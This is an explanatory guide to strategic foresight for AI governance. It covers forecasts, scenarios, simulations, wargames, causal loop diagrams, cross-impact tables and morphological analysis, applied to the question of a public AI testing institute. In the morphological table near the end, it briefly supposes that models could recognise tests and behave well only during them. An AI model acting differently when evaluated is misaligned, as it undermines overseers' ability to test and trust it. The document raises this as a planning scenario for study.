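# Strategic foresight for AI governance: scenarios, simulations and wargames

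## What strategic foresight is and when a decision about AI needs it

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Military planners and oil companies have practised it since the middle of the twentieth century, and governments and research institutes now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Practitioners work out what could plausibly happen and how a proposed policy would fare in each case, rather than trying to predict which future will come. Their main tools are scenarios, simulations and games, which usually draw on forecasts. People use these words loosely, but the methods suit different questions, and a ministry that commissions the wrong one will not learn what it needs to know.

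### Four methods and one decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a public institute to test AI models or to rely on tests by developers and private evaluators. The institute would need engineers, computers and enough access to examine the strongest systems before their developers release them. Britain has such a body, the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute takes years to staff, and most of the models it would examine do not exist yet.

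A forecast is a probability or a date for a defined event. Officials might ask how likely it is that by 2029 an AI system will complete software projects of several weeks unaided, and use the answer to decide how fast to hire. Such forecasts are getting easier to produce. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents have probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test, and the harder problem may now be how to use the forecasts. One reason, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, is that an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Forecasters can answer conditional questions instead (how likely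 is the event if the government adopts the policy, and if it does not?), but only one of the two conditions will be met, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, not necessarily the likely one. The officials could write one in which developers keep their strongest models in-house and admit outsiders on their own terms. This is easy to imagine, because four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the developer Anthropic in 2026, and the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In such a future, an institute without a legal right of access would have nothing to test. In a second scenario, anyone can download the strongest models. The institute could then test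 them freely, but if a test went badly, it would be too late to recall the model. Working through both scenarios moves the discussion from whether to build an institute to what powers it would need. The exercise doesn't show how likely either future is, and a vivid story can easily seem more likely than it is. Sceptics of *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, complain that a sequence of events can be implausible even when each step seems plausible.

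The officials could use a simulation, a computer model run many times, to see what their assumptions imply. They might model developers who gain by releasing early and lose by accidents, along with a regulator whose tests take a set number of weeks, and then vary that number. If the simulated firms stop waiting for test results once the delay passes a certain length, the speed of testing matters as well as its rigour. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sees particular promise in agent-based models, in which many actors follow rules and the overall pattern emerges from their interaction. He also warns that a model with too many actors stops being useful, since the aim is to approximate general behaviour, not to copy reality. Running the simulation more times cannot show whether real firms weigh early release against accidents in the way the modeller assumed.

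A game is a way to put that question to people. Players take roles and make decisions in an invented situation. For example, the institute's director learns on a Friday afternoon that a model due for release on Monday can help design a pathogen. The players may discover that nobody at the table has the authority to delay the release. Kilian recommends games for studying trade-offs, tipping points and unlikely but serious events. But each play follows only one path, which depends heavily on the players' starting assumptions. Sarma and colleagues note that in RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) and how much warning they thought they had.

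### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a condition in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model that would yield them. Insurers face an easier problem, because they don't know which houses will burn this year but agree on roughly how many will. With advanced AI, people disagree about both the probabilities and the model. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement over AGI to three open questions: whether present designs will get there with more data and computing power, how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research, and how quickly the economy would absorb the result. Depending on the answers, a reasonable person can expect AGI in the late 2020s or in the 2050s or later.

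Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, points to a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at prediction) debated existential risks for months. Their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge, even though they had incentives to persuade each other. Forecasters also have no base rate to work from, because AGI has never been developed before.

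A case from mathematics shows that a disputed event can happen before experts agree on how likely it is. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof on 20 November 2026. One result cannot settle which experts were better calibrated, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. But the proof came about fourteen years before the deadline, and anyone who had been waiting for the experts to agree had no warning.

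Planners can correct for forecasting errors that run in a consistent direction, as recent errors about AI progress mostly have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters did worst among the forecasting groups, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. So it is sensible to shift dates earlier. But correcting predictions of what models can do doesn't help planners predict whether governments will intervene or rival firms will cooperate, and a testing institute's usefulness also depends on what they do.

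Individual forecasts also change too much for an institute to base its budget on them. In late 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for a related milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. By November, Mother Jones was quoting him as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. An institute that matched its staffing to these estimates would have cut staff and then rehired within about a year.

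Deep uncertainty is a reason to prepare for several futures. To pick the policy with the best expected result, a government must first decide whose probabilities to believe, and under deep uncertainty it has no agreed way to do so. It can avoid that decision by choosing a policy that does tolerably well in every plausible future, though such a policy usually isn't the best in any of them. The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 would allow, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

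### What RAND found in the AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues compared expert surveys, prediction platforms and models that project from computing power, and found that the forecasts from all three had moved towards earlier dates. The table gives the medians they report. It also includes a newer round of the researcher survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, as described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

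| Who estimated | What they estimated | Earlier median | Later medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| AI researchers | Full automation of all occupations | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own, easier criteria | about 2070 (2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
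| Ajeya Cotra's model of computing needs | AI that transforms the economy | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (2022) |

The same survey put the milestones in the first two rows 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably fill every occupation. The survey team cannot fully explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues report that a change of wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even within one definition. The sample also has problems, since only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

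Another, older reason to doubt such surveys is that analyses of past predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The latest median, 18 years from the date of the question, fits that habit. But the median in the same series was 45 years in 2016, well outside that range, so something besides habit has moved the dates. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the direction in which the forecasts move as a robust signal and any particular year as a weak one.

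Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. The review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The testing institute is concerned with when a capability first exists, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous from that moment. People running a retraining programme for displaced workers can respond to changes in the labour market. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however, since people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

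The review's main advice is therefore to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to stop optimising around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is; they ask whether such a war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether it requires preparation. By the same reasoning, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate models are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

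If testing capacity, the running example, is useful in every future, a government hardly needs an exercise to decide whether to want it. The exercise can settle how large that capacity should be and what legal powers it should have, since those answers differ between futures. The claim of robustness also has two limits. By the review's own account, many such preparations would not mature in time on the shortest timelines. The review also largely assumes that investment and progress continue and does not develop a scenario of long stagnation, so a planner who relied on it alone would miss that possibility. It is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of its text under the direction of researchers who checked the facts and references.

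### Where the methods come from

Long before AI policy existed, people used scenarios to plan when they couldn't agree on the odds, and RAND did much to develop the practice. Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked there in the 1950s, studied how a nuclear war might begin and what would come after it. Because there were no past cases to count, he wrote out hypothetical chains of events and called them "scenarios", a word he took from the film business. In the same decade, his colleagues at RAND developed political games in which specialists on each country played its government in an invented crisis.

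Scenarios spread to business through the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners in London presented Shell's managers with scenarios in which oil-exporting states restricted supply and the price jumped. In October 1973, Arab producers began an embargo, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already considered this possibility. The usual account credits the scenarios with the company's quick adjustment, though much of that account comes from Shell's own planners.

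The Pentagon's games were less successful at influencing policy. In September 1964, senior American officials played SIGMA II-64, a game about escalation in Vietnam in which bombing failed to break the North's resolve. The players saw the difficulty, but the policy didn't change, and sustained bombing began the following March.

### Structural risk and Kilian's sequence

Unlike a war or an embargo, some of the harm that AI may do doesn't begin with somebody's decision to act. Analysts used to sort AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. They proposed also looking at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who make decisions, and how those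 surroundings shape the technology in turn. Structural risk is risk that arises from this interaction between AI and its social, economic and political setting, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

The railways of 1914 illustrate how a technology can shape its setting. The trains ran as intended, but on one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to push even defensively minded states into war. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how the setting can shape the technology. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time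 when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A public laboratory that tested only the vision system might well have passed it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accident. The Uber crash, for example, was also an accident. The paper adds that defining structural risk by how much the structural causes matter would leave its boundaries vague. The overlap and vagueness do little harm as long as an analyst uses the idea to find causes and does not try to assign each risk to only one category.

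If the danger lies in how actors respond to one another, a study of each actor alone will miss it. Kilian therefore proposes to join the methods in a sequence:

1. Measure the forces at work, with an index of such things as how fast AI spreads and how far institutions depend on it.
2. Simulate their interaction, using the index to set the starting conditions and varying the rules from run to run.
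3. Write up the paths that emerge as scenarios.
4. Play the scenarios as wargames (games in which opposing players' decisions change what happens next) with companies, policymakers or military planners, to find the points where a decision matters.
5. Revise the policy, and go round again.

Shell's planners wrote their scenarios from research and argument, without a simulation. Adding a simulation can reveal interactions that no author would have thought of, but it also lets early mistakes carry through to the scenario. Expert judgement fills parts of the index, and the index sets up the model, so players may mistake somebody's guess for a finding. Kilian offers the sequence as a research agenda and notes that very little work has yet applied simulation to AI governance. A government with six months and a small budget could reasonably start at the third step.

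### Which method for which question

| The question | The method | In the case of the testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it, or how soon? | Forecast | When will models need tests that today's staff cannot run? |
| Would the plan still work if the world turned out differently? | Scenarios | What if developers refuse access? |
| What follows if many actors keep reacting to one another? | Simulation | Do slow tests lead firms to skip them? |
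| What would people do under pressure, and who has the authority? | Game | Who can stop a release on a Friday night? |

Scenarios can give forecasters a more precise question than "when will AGI arrive?" As Convergence Analysis observes, a strategy will more often work in some scenarios than in all of them, so it matters whether the scenarios where it works are likelier than those where it fails.

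A decision doesn't need strategic foresight when the risk is well understood, with a record of past cases and an accepted way to measure it. Measuring the risk is then cheaper and better. For example, a border agency that wants to know how often its face-recognition system confuses two travellers should test it on a large sample and set a limit on the error rate, since developing scenarios would only delay the answer.

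Foresight is also the wrong tool for a decision already made. If the minister has signed the contracts for the institute, a game about whether to found it can only make a settled choice look as if it had survived scrutiny, and the players will notice. The minister could still learn a lot from a game about how to respond to the institute's first alarming test result, if that response is still undecided.

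## Mapping the forces, drivers and actors

Before anyone can write a scenario or run a game, somebody has to decide what belongs in it. If a planning team never thinks of insurers, none of its futures will contain any. Mapping makes that choice visible, so that other people can argue with it. In the case of the testing institute, a team could work as follows:

1. Fix the question and the time horizon. "What will happen with AI?" is too broad to map. "What would lead developers to test their models less before release, between now and 2031, and what could a public institute do about it?" is narrow enough. The horizon determines what the team can treat as fixed. Over two years, the supply of advanced chips depends mostly on existing factories, but over ten years it could change a great deal.
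2. List the actors and the drivers separately. An actor makes decisions, as a developer, a minister or an insurer does. A driver is a factor that can rise or fall, such as competition or computing cost.
3. Draw an arrow wherever a change in one driver directly causes a change in another, and note whose decisions produce the effect.
4. Find the loops, where a chain of arrows returns to its starting point.
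5. Mark where policy can act: an arrow that a law could cut, a driver that a budget could raise, or a place where a new arrow would help.

The second step is harder than one might expect. In their handbook *Systems Mapping* (2022), Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn against "container concepts" such as "technology", which cover so many things that nobody can say whether they have increased. "AI companies" is too broad in the same way, and a better driver would be "the number of companies within six months of the leader", which can rise or fall. The handbook advises starting with a small core and about twenty drivers around it, then showing the draft to as many critics as possible. The British government's 2007 map of the causes of obesity had far more than twenty drivers. It was influential, but critics called it a "horrendogram", a picture so crowded that the problem looks hopeless.

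### Kilian's categories and drivers

Kilian sorts structural risks into three categories, which give a team a more systematic place to start than a blank sheet. A team that starts with a blank sheet tends to list whatever was in the news that week.

Antecedent structural causes are social or economic conditions that precede an AI hazard and help produce it. One example is the competitive pressure behind the Uber crash. Another is the custom among programmers of publishing their work, which has served ordinary software well but also leads some developers to publish powerful models in full. Users can then remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

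In antecedent AI-system causes, the technology changes its surroundings rather than the other way round. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI that could find hidden launchers in sensor data would weaken that belief, as would merely suspecting that the other side had such a system.

Kilian describes a harmful feedback loop between China and the United States. In this account, China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. The restrictions created a black market and sped up the growth of China's own chip industry, and mutual mistrust encouraged both states to take more risks and invest more.

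Kilian added the loops to an earlier two-way division from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, and he concedes that the result is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Whether a race caused a hasty release or an earlier hasty release caused the race depends on where the analyst starts. The categories are therefore more useful for prompting questions than for classification. A team that has listed only AI's effects on society should also consider how society is shaping AI.

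Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the three basic drivers beneath the categories, and he traces each from individuals and companies through states to the whole world. In one of his chains, people already distrust what they read, and cheap tools let small groups run disinformation campaigns that reduce trust further. Governments respond with their own AI-generated messages, which give people everywhere even more reason to doubt what they see. Following the chain through the levels can reveal places to intervene. For example, a legislature could limit its own government's covert messaging, even though no regulator can order the public to trust the news.

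The three drivers are too broad to put in a diagram as they are. Trust in a chatbot, trust in a regulator and trust between two rival states can move in different directions. It is also not always clear which driver an example belongs to. Kilian classifies a company that skips safety standards because of market pressure under "trust", where many readers would have chosen "incentives". Before drawing any arrows, the team should replace each driver with a specific quantity that can rise or fall, such as the share of developers who expect their rivals to cut corners.

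### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram shows drivers joined by arrows, each with a sign. A plus means that the two drivers move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. Here is a loop in which competition shortens testing:

- Competition → testing time (minus). The closer the rivals are, the less time a developer spends on tests.
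- Testing time → distrust (minus). The more everyone tests, the less reason each developer has to suspect the others of cutting corners.
- Distrust → competition (plus). A developer who expects rivals to cut corners sees little point in holding back.

If competition increases, testing time falls, distrust rises and competition increases further, so the loop reinforces the original change. It also reinforces a change in the other direction, because if competition eases, testing time lengthens, distrust falls and competition eases further. A quick way to identify a reinforcing loop is to count its minus signs. Each one reverses the direction of the change, so an even number (including zero) cancels out and the loop is reinforcing. An odd number leaves one reversal, so the loop dampens the change and is called "balancing".

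In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker, John Sterman, who directs MIT's System Dynamics Group, calls counting the negative arrows the fast way and tracing a change around the loop "the right way", because it is easy to give an arrow the wrong sign. He adds that when people cannot agree on a sign, the arrow usually combines two separate effects. The second arrow above is an example: more testing may reassure rivals, but it also uncovers more failures, and news of those failures may increase distrust. A careful team would draw both routes, but the example here keeps only the first for simplicity.

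Sterman also insists that an arrow must represent a cause, not a correlation. The arrow from competition to testing has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also took account of their opponent's choice in the previous round, which is consistent with the idea that suspicion of a rival intensifies the race. An idealised game is weak evidence about companies with lawyers, reputations and billions of dollars at stake, but many arrows in such diagrams have no supporting evidence at all.

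A law that sets a fixed minimum testing period cuts the first arrow, at least for developers who would otherwise test for less time. Competition can no longer shorten their tests, so the loop stops. A dampening loop requires a response that grows with competitive pressure. For example, a law could let the institute lengthen the required tests whenever developers begin to release models faster. Competition then raises the required testing time (plus), which raises actual testing time (plus), which lowers distrust (minus), which affects competition as before (plus). This loop is dampening because it has a single minus sign.

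The old loop is still there, however, and whether the new one outweighs it depends on the sizes of the effects, which the signs do not show. Suppose that each extra point of competitive pressure cuts testing by two weeks, each lost week adds 0.3 points of distrust, and each point of distrust adds one point of pressure. The first point of pressure then adds another 0.6 points, which add another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 points.

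If the institute adds one week of testing for every point of pressure, testing still falls by a week on balance. The loop returns 0.3 of a point, and the original point grows to about 1.4. If the institute adds three weeks instead, testing rises by a week, the loop returns −0.3, and the original point shrinks to about 0.8. The diagram is the same for both rules, but only the three-week rule makes the system dampen pressure overall.

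A rule requiring longer tests may not make developers run them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users and developers adapting to one another, finds that unsafe development becomes attractive once complying costs more than the expected penalty for being caught, even if users monitor developers at the start. The link from required to actual testing therefore depends on inspectors and fines.

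Competition may also weaken the rule meant to restrain it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 participants, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's anonymous replies. One participant wrote that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation and can shift the priorities of bodies such as the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If so, the team must draw another route: competition increases lobbying, lobbying reduces the required testing time, and tests get shorter. This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Another comment in the study proposes that developers form a mutual insurance company and use it to police each other. If the insurer charged members more when they tested less, it could dampen the race without relying on a regulator to withstand lobbying.

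Kilian's example diagram marks two loops, one about the information environment and one about unequal power, and both are reinforcing. That is natural in a paper about danger, but if a map had only reinforcing loops, every disturbance would keep growing. Most real systems contain some restraint, so a team that has found no dampening loops should probably look again. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) gives periodic audits as an example of a dampening loop in AI governance.

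### Cross-impact analysis

A diagram with twenty drivers can have hundreds of arrows, which makes it hard to see which drivers matter most. In cross-impact analysis, experts instead fill in a table, judging how each driver directly affects every other. Each row shows a driver's effects on the others, and each column shows their effects on it. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) describes this layout for one version of the method. The invented scores below run from 0 (no direct effect) to 3 (strong). They omit plus and minus signs because a +3 and a −3 would cancel out when added, making a driver with strong effects appear to have none.

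| Effect of the row on the column | Computing cost | Competition | Testing time | Distrust | Row sum (influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Competition | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Testing time | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Distrust | 0 | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |
| Column sum (dependence) | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 18 |

Computing cost has considerable influence on the other drivers but hardly depends on them, so planners should treat it as an external force and vary it between scenarios. Competition strongly influences the other drivers and also depends strongly on them. A policy that reduces competition would have wide effects, but the other drivers may push it back up. Testing time depends on the other drivers more than it influences them, so it is useful to monitor, but regulating it alone may have disappointing results.

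These sums count only direct effects. Testing time hardly affects competition directly (a score of 1), but it affects distrust (2), which strongly affects competition (3). A common way to include such indirect effects is to multiply the scores along every two-step path and add the products. With paths that return to their starting point left out, computing cost scores 22, distrust 13, competition 10 and testing time 9. Competition, which had the most direct influence, is now third.

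The new order calls for caution because the scores are only rankings. A 3 is more than a 1, but nobody has established that it is three times as much. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026), which develops a way to derive indirect influence from such tables, notes that even adding the scores, as is commonly done, treats them as quantities, which they formally are not. Multiplying them assumes even more. A cautious team would act on a result only if it survives small changes to the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) includes a check of this kind, drawing a slightly different table for each run to reflect the experts' uncertainty.

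The name covers more than one technique. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes a version in which experts estimate how likely one event is if another occurs. According to the paper, this version establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping looks for causes. The paper calls the technique very complex and suggests that companies reserve it for particularly important decisions, such as those that depend on how competition will develop over the coming years. A commissioner should ask which version the consultants mean, since a correlation does not show what would happen if a government intervened.

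### Pathways from hazard to harm

Loop diagrams suit questions about a whole system. To study a single harm, analysts more often draw a pathway, a chain of steps from a hazard to the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes a pathway for each of six risks, and these show how much the points where policy can intervene vary from risk to risk.

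In the biological case, a developer releases a tool for designing organisms, and a malicious user uses it to design a pathogen, then produces and releases it. Policy can act upstream by limiting what the tool can do, or downstream by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin's gradual loss of control begins with AI that is good at many jobs and ends with people losing their livelihoods and autonomy. Upstream measures are difficult here because people want AI that can do these jobs, so policy has to act mostly downstream, by managing how AI enters the economy and meeting people's basic needs. In the geopolitical case, a race raises tension until some small event starts a war. The remedies lie mostly in relations between states, so a testing institute could do very little here, though it could do a lot in the biological case.

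Chin gives one scenario per risk and no probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this limits what a government can do with the pathways. In their view, scenarios need estimates to support real trade-offs, and estimates alone miss part of the risk. Most published numbers measure what a model can do, which they consider an input to a risk estimate. You cannot tell from a high score on a hacking test who would attack whom, or how well the target would defend itself.

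*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two ways of estimating missing numbers in risk models. The first starts with a chosen scenario and estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much an AI model with a given test score would change each figure. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

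The network deals better with steps that depend on one another. If two steps each have a 10 percent chance of success and are independent, an attacker completes both 1 percent of the time. If the same skill decides both, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which they think is rarely justified. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to check for dependence, and in a network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 cases, which few experts would fill in with care.

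A more basic problem for structural risk is that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. It can show competition affecting testing and testing affecting distrust, but not distrust affecting competition in turn. Modellers can get round this by giving each year its own copy of every variable, so that distrust in 2027 affects competition in 2028, but this makes the network much larger. For the race between developers, a causal loop diagram is a better place to start, even though it is vague about the size of each effect.

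The choice of method has legal consequences too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Two developers could therefore both comply but produce estimates that are not comparable.

### A structural risk index

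Maps show how forces connect, but a government will also want to know how strong they are and whether they are growing. The index at the start of Kilian's sequence is meant to measure this. He models it on the political risk indices that companies consult before investing abroad. It has four dimensions with two variables each. Analysts would score every variable on a common scale, such as 1 to 10. Where no statistics exist, experts would base the scores on press reports and policy documents. The last two columns of the table give scores for two invented countries, with higher scores meaning more pressure on society.

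| Dimension | Variables | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Acceleration (pace of AI progress); propagation (spread to people, firms and states) | 9 | 5 |
| Integration | Commercial use; defence use | 7 | 5 |
| Policy | Increase (good policies adopted); decrease (refusal or retreat) | 3 | 7 |
| Dependence | Individual; organisational | 3 | 6 |

In the policy row, more good policy should lower the pressure and more backsliding should raise it, so analysts must reverse one of the two variables before combining them. Otherwise, a country that adopts good laws will look more dangerous.

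With equal weights, Y comes out worse, with an average of 5.75 against 5.5 for X. If diffusion counts double, X comes out worse, with 6.2 against Y's 5.6. The order changes once diffusion counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other dimensions. Kilian does not specify any weights, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a weight of 1.2 over 1.3.

The index also contains some unnoticed weights. Kilian says organisational dependence is quite similar to integration, so a country whose firms adopt AI quickly may score high on both, and the index will then count much the same fact twice. Averaging also lets strong policy offset rapid diffusion point for point, as if the two never affected each other, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of risk centred on interaction.

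The measurements are still useful. The four separate scores are more informative than the total. They show that X has a technology that is spreading fast under fairly good rules, while Y has weak rules and a population that already relies on AI. The two countries need different policies, whichever ranks first. An index is also safer for tracking one country over time, with the weights held constant, than for comparing countries. A ministry that must publish a ranking should also publish the weight at which the order changes.

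### Beliefs, sizes and delays

All these methods depend on what the people applying them believe. In a causal loop diagram, an arrow based on a hunch looks the same as one based on twenty years of data. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023), a paper on the field that gave rise to these diagrams, warns that a model can mislead observers when the modelers do not discuss where its causal structure came from and how confident they are in it.

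The simplest remedy is to label every arrow with its source and a level of confidence. In the loop above, the arrow from competition to testing would cite an experiment, and the one from testing to distrust would be marked as a guess. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn go further and have the people involved in a system build the map, with a separate colour for unclear links and notes where participants disagree. This adds knowledge that an analyst working alone would lack, but the map may still be wrong, since developers and officials in the same room may share a blind spot or an interest in leaving something out. A government with enough time could have a second group draw its own map independently. Where the two maps differ on an arrow, the team can delete it and check whether the recommended policy still makes sense.

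The other common complaint is that the signs don't show how large an effect is or how long it takes. If the institute takes a year to notice that releases have sped up and to lengthen its tests, the rush may be over by the time the longer tests begin. A slow enough response can make a dampening loop swing back and forth instead of settling. To capture this, modellers use stock-and-flow diagrams, which separate what accumulates (such as trained evaluators) from the rates at which it changes (hiring and resignations). *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) describes them as the bridge from a drawing to a computer simulation.

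*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) shows how the extra precision can help. In its model, controversies reduce public trust in AI-driven governance, and the level of trust in turn affects how many controversies people perceive. A single scandal changes the system's current state but not the model's underlying parameters, and whether trust can recover depends on those parameters. After a bad month, a minister would want to know whether the state or the parameters had changed, which can't be determined from plus and minus signs.

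A model with numbers still depends on its makers' beliefs, but adding numbers helps identify which beliefs are worth checking. In the testing loop, the key assumption is whether the institute can add more than two weeks of tests for each extra point of competitive pressure. The race begins to ease if it can, but keeps reinforcing itself if the institute adds less than two weeks.

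## Building a set of alternative futures

A map of drivers shows what could change. To build futures from it, a planning team has to choose which changes to combine, and even a short list of drivers allows more combinations than anyone could study. Most of the work is therefore deciding which futures to leave out, and a careless team may drop the one that would have changed the decision. Planners can cross two drivers, check every combination for consistency, suppose that the assumptions behind a plan fail, or write out one future in detail.

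### Two axes, four futures

In the commonest method, a team picks two drivers that matter a great deal to the decision and whose course it cannot foresee. It reduces each to two extremes and crosses them. For the testing institute, the axes could be the pace of AI progress and access to the strongest models:

| | Developers keep the strongest models in-house | Anyone can download the strongest models |
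|---|---|---|
| **Gradual progress** | The institute has time to negotiate access but nothing to test until it succeeds | The institute can test at leisure, but its warnings come after release |
| **Fast progress** | By the time the institute gets access, the developer is using a stronger model | New models spread faster than anyone can test them |

A team can do this in a day, and ministers can remember four futures. But the futures depend mostly on which two drivers the team picks as axes. Five drivers give ten possible pairs, and each pair produces a different set of four futures. Any driver that isn't on an axis tends to drop out of the discussion, so a team using this grid might never ask whether the institute's tests work.

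The axes should also vary independently. Competition would be a poor choice because it depended on almost every other factor in the cross-impact table. Computing cost would be better. If two axes tend to move together, two of the four corners will describe implausible worlds, and the team will waste time trying to justify them.

A grid can have more than two values on each side. Convergence Analysis crosses three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine futures. The example also shows why planners should combine drivers. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy safety to hard safety, but want AGI sooner if safety turned out to be easy, because the benefits would arrive earlier. Planners who looked at each driver alone would miss this. Convergence Analysis also describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, who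 had to look at their variables largely one at a time because the full set had 486 combinations.

### Morphological analysis by hand

Morphological analysis makes larger sets manageable. A team lists the possible conditions of each driver and keeps only the combinations that are consistent. It saves labour by judging pairs of conditions instead of whole futures. Here are five drivers for the testing institute, with three conditions each:

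| Driver | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Stalls | Continues steadily | Accelerates |
| Leading developers | Dozens at a similar level | A few within months of each other | One a year ahead |
| Strongest models | Free to download | For hire through a hosted service | In-house only |
| Governments | Separate national rules | Binding agreement | All-out race |
| Tests | Reliable | Miss some dangers | Models recognise tests and behave well during them |

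The futures leave out the institute's legal powers because the government will choose those. The team should test each option for those powers in every future.

The table's five drivers have three conditions each, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. There are ten ways to choose two drivers, and each choice gives nine pairs of conditions, so the team has only 90 pairs to judge. At a minute per pair, that takes an hour and a half. Each pair appears in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, because the other three drivers can vary freely, so ruling out a pair removes all 27.

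Suppose the team rules out three pairs:

- **One developer is a year ahead, and its models are free to download.** Rivals could copy the best model on the day of its release, which would end the lead. This removes 27 combinations and leaves 216.
- **Progress stalls, and governments are in an all-out race.** The team doubts that states would spend so heavily on a technology that had stopped improving. This removes 24 more and leaves 192.
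- **The strongest models are free to download, and governments are in an all-out race.** A government in a race would hardly let its rival take the best models. This removes 12 more and leaves 180.

Each pair occurs in 27 combinations, but the later exclusions remove fewer because some of their combinations have already gone.

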